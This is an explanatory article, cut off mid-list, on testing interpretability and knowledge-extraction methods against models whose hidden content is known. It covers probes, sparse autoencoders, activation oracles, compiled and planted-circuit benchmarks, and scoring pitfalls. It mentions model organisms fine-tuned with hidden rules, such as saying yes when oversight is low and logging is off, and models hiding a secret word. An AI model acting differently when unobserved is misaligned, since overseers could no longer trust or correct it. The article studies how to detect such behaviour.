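# Testing knowledge extraction on models whose hidden content is known

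## What a test with planted truth is and why knowledge extraction needs one

Neural networks trained to make predictions learn things that nobody wrote into them, and interpretability research tries to read this knowledge from the networks' internals. A test with planted truth checks whether the reading is correct. Researchers put known content into a model, and an analyst who hasn't been told what it is examines the model and reports what it contains. The researchers then compare the report with what they put in.

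A good first example is Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, which flips it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, written as "E3, D3, C4" and so on. Its vocabulary was sixty words, one for each square a player can move to (the four central squares start out full). The data included no description of the board, discs, colours or rules, and no indication that B4 and C4 are neighbours. After training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

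Suppose someone who has never heard of Othello can inspect every number in this model. Could they work out that the numbers represent a grid, that each cell has three possible states, and that a move must trap pieces to be legal? The board and the rules are the planted truth here, meaning structure that the experimenters put into a model or its training data and can therefore check findings against. The analyst is the person or AI agent who inspects the model. A testbed is the model, or set of models, together with the rules for scoring what the analyst recovers. If the network keeps track of the board internally, researchers say it has a world model, which is an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that produced its training data.

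### Microscope AI

One reason for wanting to extract knowledge from networks is microscope AI, a proposal from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that this was his interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah thought people worried about advanced AI had accepted too easily that somebody must build agents, systems that take actions in the world. He proposed instead training a model only to predict some body of data, looking inside it for what it had learned, and using the insight to guide whatever actions people wanted to take. For example, a microscope would give its users the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate must have absorbed in order to produce translations.

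In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger described microscope AI in two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, using interpretability tools to check that it performs no optimization, meaning that it doesn't search for the best way to reach some goal. They then use the tools to find out what the model learned. Hubinger saw problems with both steps. A world model good enough to answer "what is this person's best action?" may have to run an optimizer internally, so prediction may not be cleanly separable from optimization. And while it was already clear by 2020 that developers could train powerful predictors, he left open how hard it would be to extract their knowledge. By Hubinger's account, Olah himself thought that microscopes would probably lose to agents in open competition.

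Researchers have extracted knowledge from models on a small scale. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list examples ranging from chess to the shapes of immune cells, and they expect deeper ones as the methods improve.

### What the analyst has to work with

The Othello model is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It turns each move into a list of 512 numbers and passes the lists through eight layers. Each layer updates every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier moves, and after the last layer the model outputs a probability for each possible next move. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for a given input, so the opening E3, D3, C4 produces different activations from another opening.

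An analyst with black-box access can only supply inputs and read outputs, for example by entering some moves and seeing what the model predicts. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and most of the tools described below depend on it.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a labelled quantity from activations. Li and colleagues trained one for each square of the board to classify it as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This is evidence that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat a successful probe as only a hypothesis.

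To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the model's activations and see whether its output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues altered activations until the probe read square E6 as black instead of white, then checked whether the model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In an ordinary language model, an analyst can copy activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

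Attribution scores each input or component by how much it affected an output. In an Othello model, for example, one can flip a single disc on the model's internal board, record how much the probability of a move changes, and repeat this for every disc. Gradient-based methods estimate such effects for all inputs at once from how steeply the output changes with each input. This takes little compute, but the estimates are approximate and sometimes poor.

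A probe needs a target, and an analyst may not have one. Inspecting neurons one by one helps little, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing features as overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these features. It is trained without labels to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a model of DNA, for instance, one direction might be active only on short fragments. An analyst still has to work out what each direction means.

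Two newer tools produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the model is keeping a particular word secret. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. One turns activations into text, and the other rebuilds the activations from that text alone.

### The checking problem

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describe human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, H and M. Knowledge extraction is most useful in M − H, which contains what only the machine knows, but its results are easiest to check in the overlap, M ∩ H.

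Schut and colleagues looked for M − H knowledge, which machines have and humans lack, in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. They extracted chess concepts from it and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. The check is ingenious, but it depends on the fact that anyone can measure how well AlphaZero plays chess, so learning to move like it is presumably an improvement. Schut and colleagues picked chess partly because its truths are easier to validate than those at the frontiers of science or medicine.

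Researchers who study a model trained on real medical data have no known answer to check their findings against. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to learn from Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The researchers expected methylation, a chemical marking of the DNA, to drive its predictions. A sparse autoencoder combined with attribution pointed instead to nine directions that all tracked fragment length, which nobody had systematically studied as a sign of Alzheimer's. They then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95, so the classifier could be nearly useless or excellent. Even a narrower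 interval would not show whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the samples were collected, a limitation Goodfire acknowledges.

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, using data from a total of 41,628 patients. It found 397 concepts with 4,463 significant links to later disease, and between 55% and 74% of the links that could be tested held up in three further groups of patients. This is good evidence that many of the links exist in patients, but weaker evidence about the extraction method. Nobody knows what else the underlying models had learned, so the share that the method found is unknown. When a link fails to replicate, the cause could be the extraction, the model or the hospitals' records.

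Some of the concepts in *Glyph* were already familiar. For example, a concept for cirrhosis of the liver predicted later liver cancer in all four patient groups, as any hepatologist would expect. Such rediscoveries are reassuring, but a finding from M ∩ H may have come from the analyst instead of the model. This risk is clearest with probes, because somebody has to label the data, so a probe can find only concepts that its maker already had in mind. Li and colleagues knew that the board had 64 squares in three states before they trained any probes. Kenneth Li acknowledged this in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an article for the online magazine The Gradient, where he listed as an open question how to recover the board and the rules without assuming them.

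An analyst who knows what the answer should be can also pick the one that looks right from thousands of SAE directions and label it accordingly. An AI agent that has read the medical literature can guess that cirrhosis leads to cancer without examining the model at all. Interpretability has a record of persuasive accounts that later turned out to be false, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that its researchers commonly mistake hypotheses for conclusions.

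### Ways of planting an answer

Planting a truth in a model lets someone know the answer while the analyst does not. Experimenters do this in three main ways.

Researchers can build a synthetic world, such as a board game, simulated planets or an invented grammar, and generate all of the training data from rules they chose. The model learns from nothing else, so the answer key covers everything there was to learn. The drawback is that a small network trained on Othello moves is very different from a model trained on much of the internet.

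Researchers can also start from an existing language model and implant a rule, a fact or a habit by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of examples. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, each by a hidden rule. For example, a rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and a risk score exceeds 70. They trained the rules into the weights because a tool could have read a rule directly from the prompt. A model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, belief or rule is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. If the original model is also available, the analyst can compare the internals of the two, which is called model diffing. One concern with implants is that narrow fine-tuning may store things differently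 from ordinary training.

Later scientific discoveries can also be used to test extraction, though the term "planted truth" fits them only loosely because nobody plants them. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing in its training data was written. If scientists establish something after that date, their discovery can be used to check what an analyst extracts from the older model. This test comes closest to the purpose of microscope AI. It is also the least strict, because an analyst who finds nothing may have been studying a model that never learned the fact.

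### The steps of a test

Before planting anything, experimenters have to decide what will count as the truth. Task-level truth is what the model was trained to compute or predict, such as the rules of Othello. Mechanism-level truth is how the model's internal parts compute it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws a related distinction between the process that generated the data and the features that influence the model's prediction. The two kinds of truth differ whenever a model gets its answers by a shortcut, so an analyst who correctly described the shortcut would fail a test marked against the rules.

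The next step is to decide how to score the analyst, preferably before anyone opens the model. The analyst might have to state the planted rule or use it to predict the model's output on new inputs. Either way, the score should be compared with what the same analyst could achieve with black-box access alone, because a white-box tool shouldn't get credit for an answer the analyst could get by asking the model.

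Then the experimenters build the model and confirm that it learned what they meant to plant. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples. Without this check, a failure to find the rule could have meant that the model had never learned it.

Blinding the analyst is an old idea in this field. Olah's team at OpenAI played an "auditing game" to practice it. One researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

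A good result on planted content may not carry over to models in which nobody planted anything. In earlier studies, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all helped analysts uncover implanted behaviours. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried the same kinds of tool on behaviours that had arisen by themselves in two ordinary language models. None of the tools improved an AI agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The two models had 8 and 27 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this result holds for frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given time.

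## Choosing what to plant: the right answer or the way it is computed

Anyone who trains a network on data generated by known rules can check findings against those rules, which are the task-level truth. Mechanism-level truth is harder to get. It consists of which intermediate quantities the network computes, where they are, and how they combine into the answer. Knowing the rules isn't enough to establish this, because there is usually more than one way to follow them.

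A small example is the exclusive-or of two bits, a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Another is to add the bits and take the remainder after dividing by 2, called a sum modulo 2.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a + b | Output of both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
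| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two methods give the same output on all four possible inputs, so black-box testing cannot tell them apart. Their intermediate values differ, since one method produces two bits and the other produces a single sum, but a probe would still be of little help. The sum is 2 exactly when a AND b is 1, so a probe trained to read "a AND b" could succeed on a network that only adds.

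An intervention can distinguish a network that uses the logical formula from one that adds. Suppose an analyst runs the network on (1, 1), saves the value of a OR b, and copies it into a run on (0, 0). If the network uses the logical formula, it then holds a 1 for OR and a 0 for AND, so its output changes from 0 to 1. If the network adds, the only intermediate value to copy is the sum, and its output stays 0 because a sum of 2 gives the same output as a sum of 0.

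Larger tasks allow more ways to compute the answer. For example, a network that checks whether brackets match might count them or keep a stack. Sometimes the network has not even learned the rule that defines the task. In one puzzle posed to interpretability researchers, a small transformer turned out not to have learned the rule that generated its labels.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained on this task and described an algorithm that resembles reading a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues then trained many more networks to add whole numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59, and argued that some of these networks used a different algorithm.

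Both algorithms start by placing each number t on a circle at angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that varies from circle to circle. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of a and b and scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Adding angles takes multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer can multiply with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input.

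In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The network can therefore find the answer by checking which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint, using absolute values and no multiplication. The score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), where the extra first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

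That factor makes some sums indistinguishable on a single circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums differ. Networks compensate for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

The factor also gives researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart, because a pizza network's confidence in the right answer should depend on a − b. It did in a network whose attention the researchers had held constant. For each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%. In a standard transformer, confidence didn't depend on a − b. Both networks solved the task perfectly. When the researchers varied the strength of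 attention, networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this account in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded the two original networks and plotted the input to the first layer of neurons. Both plots showed the filled disc that averaging produces, whereas a clock should have put the points on the edge of the circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks looked much the same, and they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes both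 networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

The measurements in *The Clock and the Pizza* did separate the two networks, but researchers disagree about whether the difference is big enough to count as a different algorithm. The answer key can't settle this, because the experimenters planted addition and left the mechanism to training. Two groups studied the same weights and came to different conclusions about the mechanism.

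### When many explanations pass the same tests

Stricter tests may also fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. It was small enough for them to search almost exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's parts and connections that produce some behaviour, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 consistent labellings per circuit.

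They also worked in the other direction. They picked two of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that a network of this depth could implement, then searched for neurons that behaved as each formula predicted under every intervention. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data can determine its value uniquely. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues conclude that these explanations are not identifiable. As they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks, but the improvement levelled off after four gates.

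Whether it matters that several explanations fit a network depends on what they are for. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that allows it, and Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable. It is harder to justify a claim to have found the algorithm the network uses, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't necessarily help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler.

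Researchers have since found similar results in small language models, not only in tiny networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three models questions with a hidden middle step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the easier question of who the main character is usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough on their own.

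Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran an automated circuit search 15 times in each of five models, using the same copying task but varying how common the words were. The 75 resulting circuits contained different connections, yet they worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Scoring an analyst by overlap with a known circuit could therefore penalize them for finding an equally good version of it.

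### Planting the mechanism

Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing the mechanism themselves, most directly by writing the model's weights instead of training them. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights.

For example, a program might compute what fraction of the letters so far are x. It marks each position 1 if the letter there is x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr implements the marking in a layer of neurons and the averaging in an attention head. Experimenters then know what every part does, and as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, they can use the compiled network to check whether other tools' explanations are correct.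 Researchers have also trained a model to recover the complete program from Tracr weights, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

However, compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and its features never overlap, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A tool could therefore do well on Tracr's networks and be useless on trained ones, where features do overlap.

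Gupta and colleagues instead train a network by gradient descent, the usual method, while forcing it to follow a mechanism they chose. They begin with a causal graph, which lists the intermediate values and how each depends on the others, and assign each value to a component of the network. Training relies on interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another.

In a post describing follow-up work, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain these interventions using the sum a + b + c. Suppose the graph computes a + b first and then adds c. On the input (10, 20, 30), the first step gives 30. Copying that value into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 30 + 3 = 33. If the component held b + c instead, the copied value would be 50 and the result would be 1 + 50 = 51.

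The method, called strict interchange intervention training, penalizes the network for three things:

1. giving a wrong answer on an ordinary input;
2. giving a different output from the graph's after the same swap in both;
3. changing its output at all after a swap in a component that the graph doesn't use.

The third penalty is new. An earlier version of the method never intervened on unused components, and Gupta and colleagues use a network that computes 3x + 2 to show how this can fail. Only one of the network's three nodes is supposed to compute the answer. The network can answer perfectly and pass every swap on that node even if the other two also affect the output, which would make the graph an incorrect description of the network.

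InterpBench contains 86 networks trained with all three penalties, 85 of them from RASP programs. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary networks. The researchers compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which keeps only the connections whose removal changes the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Other researchers have since used networks of this kind to test AI agents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a set of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components for this purpose.

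InterpBench's networks are more realistic than Tracr's, but they are still very small, and each runs a single algorithm. The answer key may also be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the planted circuit affected the output. They note that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspect that two unused components could learn to compensate for each other, because the training swaps only one at a time. Their fix is to swap a random half of the unused components together.

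### Benchmarks without a planted mechanism

Many tests don't rely on a known mechanism. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some work on numbers, some work on strings of letters, and others imitate parts of a language model by responding to a topic or recalling facts. For example, a function might return a country's capital unless the country is in South America. A language model with only black-box access to the function must describe it or write a program that reproduces it.

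FIND scored programs by running them on test inputs, and scored descriptions by having a second language model use each one to pick the matching example out of three. GPT-4, the strongest analyst tested, succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions. Its success rate on string functions depended heavily on the scoring method, at 23% by the program test and 82% by the description test. Overall, it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so these figures are weak evidence of what an agent could do now. Even a perfect score on FIND would not show that an agent knows how a function computes its output.

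*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examines mechanisms in ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its four tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and indirect object identification, in which a model must infer, for example, that when Mary and John go to a shop and John gives away an apple, Mary receives it.

For circuit localization, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers keep only the highest-ranked ones, overwrite the rest with activations from a contrasting input, and measure how much the behaviour differs from the full model's. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average the differences, so 0 is the best score. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, random rankings scored 0.75 and EAP-IG-inputs, which is gradient-based and did best overall, scored 0.03.

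A low score means that the chosen connections are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the method has recovered the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues therefore included one network with a planted circuit, built in the manner of InterpBench. The method that measures each connection's effect by intervening on it had the best score on GPT-2, at 0.02. On the planted circuit it got 0.28 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random rankings got 0.44. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ and this slow method ran on fewer examples. Still, the GPT-2 result alone gave no reason to expect a worse-than-random score on the planted circuit.

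In the other half of MIB, which concerns causal variables, researchers propose an algorithm and try to locate one of its intermediate values in the model. In the sum 17 + 25, for instance, the units carry a one, while in 30 + 47 they don't. If an analyst has found where the model stores the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, the most successful methods got the predicted answer 66% of the time in Llama 3.1 and 46% in Gemma 2. Because these models have no planted mechanism, it is hard to tell whether the methods missed the carry or the models don't add that way.

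MIB is more informative about how methods compare. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the position of the correct multiple-choice answer in Gemma 2, a method that used the proposed algorithm as supervision averaged 79% across layers, compared with 56% for selecting individual neurons and 48% for selecting SAE features.

### Why each explanation still needs checking

Even a very good benchmark score can't establish that a particular explanation of a particular model is right. Test builders don't know which algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, and forcing a known algorithm on a network may make it unrealistic. A method could therefore rank high on InterpBench by exploiting quirks of how the benchmark's networks were made.

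Explanations also rest on assumptions that may hold in one model and fail in another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), a position paper, lists several for experiments that copy activations. One is that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, and another is that copying doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive.

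In a small model answering questions about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that the model needed to be on but that showed no sign of carrying information about any particular country. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also did almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Without this second test, the zeroing results would look like evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals.

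The reply is that benchmarks are for choosing methods, and that each explanation the chosen method produces then needs its own controls. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a large one. This argument is mostly persuasive, but the gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because of the training method. They suspect that this is why some gradient-based methods did badly. Such a method could fail on InterpBench and still work on ordinary models.

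### Which level suits which question

Task-level truth is mostly enough for learning about the world. Someone who wants to know whether the length of DNA fragments predicts Alzheimer's disease has little reason to care which neurons measure the length. Non-identifiability also does little harm here, since all 85 of Méloux and colleagues' circuits compute exclusive-or. But if a model may be relying on a shortcut, the analyst has to find out which information the prediction depends on.

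Testing a claim about a model's reasoning requires knowing how the model computes its answer. The claim that a model identified Simba before it answered Scar is about an intermediate step, and the model could have reached the same answer by other routes. The first step of microscope AI requires this knowledge too, because developers must confirm that a model performs no internal search for the best way to reach a goal. A model that searches could make the same predictions as one that doesn't, so developers would want to try their tools first on networks where they already know whether a search takes place.

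## Scoring a recovery and ruling out false success

In the earlier example from *Pando*, the planted rule is to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and a risk score exceeds 70. An analyst who reports that the model answers yes when oversight is low and the risk score exceeds 70 has found two of the three conditions. How good that result looks depends on the measure.

One measure is how well the analyst's account predicts the model's output on held-out inputs, which the analyst hasn't seen. This measure is objective, but a bad account can score well on it. If oversight is low in half of the cases, logging is off in half, and the score exceeds 70 in 30%, all independently, the model answers yes only 7.5% of the time. The analyst's account and the account "it always answers no" would each be right in 92.5% of cases. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, the analyst's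 account would be right about 96% of the time and the always-no account 50%.

Karvonen and colleagues chose their test cases with more care. They had an AI agent investigate odd behaviours by editing prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". A second agent had to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. The edits that made no difference were ones the first agent had considered promising, so the second couldn't easily dismiss them. The descriptions from a natural language autoencoder almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

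Accuracy can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes an oracle that got 50% on a yes-or-no test for sycophancy because it answered "no" to almost everything. But its internal score for "yes" was higher on a true case than on a false one 83% of the time, so it had useful information.

If there are several planted items, experimenters can measure coverage, the share of planted items that the analyst found, and precision, the share of the analyst's claims that are true. The analyst above has a coverage of two thirds and perfect precision. False claims don't lower coverage, so an analyst can raise it by listing many guesses. An analyst who makes only one safe claim can get perfect precision despite missing the other items. Measured precision can also be too low if the analyst makes a true claim about something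 the model learned by accident, because the answer key doesn't include it.

Precision usually trades off against the share of cases answered. When Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle for a secret word a model was hiding, it was right 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This raised precision to 94.3% but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Out of 100 cases, the oracle went from about 47 correct answers to about 18, with about one wrong answer remaining.

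*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how much to trust an oracle's answers on the same kind of task. Asking the oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. The best method was to have it score every word on a list of possible answers, but an analyst rarely has such a list for a model whose content is unknown. Without one, agreement among twenty sampled answers worked best.

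Experimenters can also score whether interventions have the effects that the analyst predicted. For example, if a direction in the activations stores the risk score, increasing the activations along that direction should change some of the model's answers from no to yes. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone, but it doesn't rule out rival explanations, as Méloux and colleagues showed with their two formulas for exclusive-or. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that if researchers allow a very flexible mapping between an explanation and the activations, the explanation can score well even when the network works differently.

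### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model too, so it may learn to do the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. ELMo can't have learned labels that somebody made up afterwards, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. They defined:

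selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorize almost anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

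Selectivity can also change the conclusion of a comparison. Linear probes for part of speech had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on a version of the network with untrained layers. Their accuracies were nearly the same, 96.6% and 96.3%, which alone might suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network leaves each word's identity easy to read, and that the probe can use this to look up the word's usual part of speech.

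Other researchers accept the need for controls but dispute this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it is always one or the other, so the ideal probe for it memorizes a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that got 74% on random labels. That would make it the least selective method tested, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. This seems only partly right to me, because the activations supply the word's identity but the probe still has to learn which label goes with it.

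The objection matters less for planted truths, where experimenters can choose a control to match the shortcut they suspect.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

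### Lucky and vague matches

An analyst who makes enough guesses will eventually get one right by luck. If each guess has an independent chance p of matching the answer key, the chance of at least one match in n guesses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 guesses and a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For the chance of a false success to stay below 5%, each guess could have no more than about a 0.26% chance of matching.

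In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found what looks like this effect in Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a language model and has the model describe it. Patchscopes produces one description for every layer of the describing model, and researchers usually count the answer as recovered if any description contains it. Li and her coauthors fine-tuned a model on made-up people with randomly assigned tastes. Patchscopes named the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time, but no more than 10% for country, food, drink or music. Lucky matches probably explain the higher scores, because there are few common sports and board games. When the tastes were also invented, Patchscopes scored zero in every category.

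Vague guesses raise p. "Something to do with decisions about risk" would match many of the rules in *Pando*, and a lenient judge might accept it for all of them. The judge is usually another language model, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such judges are noisy on open-ended answers. Experimenters can estimate p by giving the judge an analyst's report on one model with the answer key for another, since any match it accepts is false.

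The more neurons or directions a search covers, the more likely it is to find a match by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of places searched, standard methods found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake in a language model with random weights, where some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction removes that result but not other false findings, including some from sparse autoencoders trained on random networks. The paper therefore recommends running the whole analysis on randomized networks too. Twenty of them are enough for a significance test at the 5% level.

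### Tools that return what they already knew

Activation oracles and similar tools are language models with their own knowledge, so a correct answer may come from the tool itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with LIT, an earlier tool of the same kind. They first applied it to a model that had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. LIT, which had never seen these facts, got none of them right. The researchers then taught LIT the facts and applied it to a model that had never learned them. A faithful tool should have scored zero, but LIT named the right favourite food 45% of the time.

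These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and later oracles can recover some planted secrets. Still, LIT failed to report information that one model contained and reported information that another lacked, which is hard to explain if it was reading activations faithfully.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether trained tools find anything that a search through stored examples would miss. Their agent, HARP, released in July 2026, needs no training. It has a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the text around it. Given an unfamiliar activation, HARP works as follows:

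1. It retrieves the most similar activations and reads their texts, without seeing the text that produced the unfamiliar one.
2. It guesses a shared theme, such as music, and averages the activations that fit to get a direction for it.
3. It subtracts that direction from the original activation and searches again, to check that the theme has gone and look for another.

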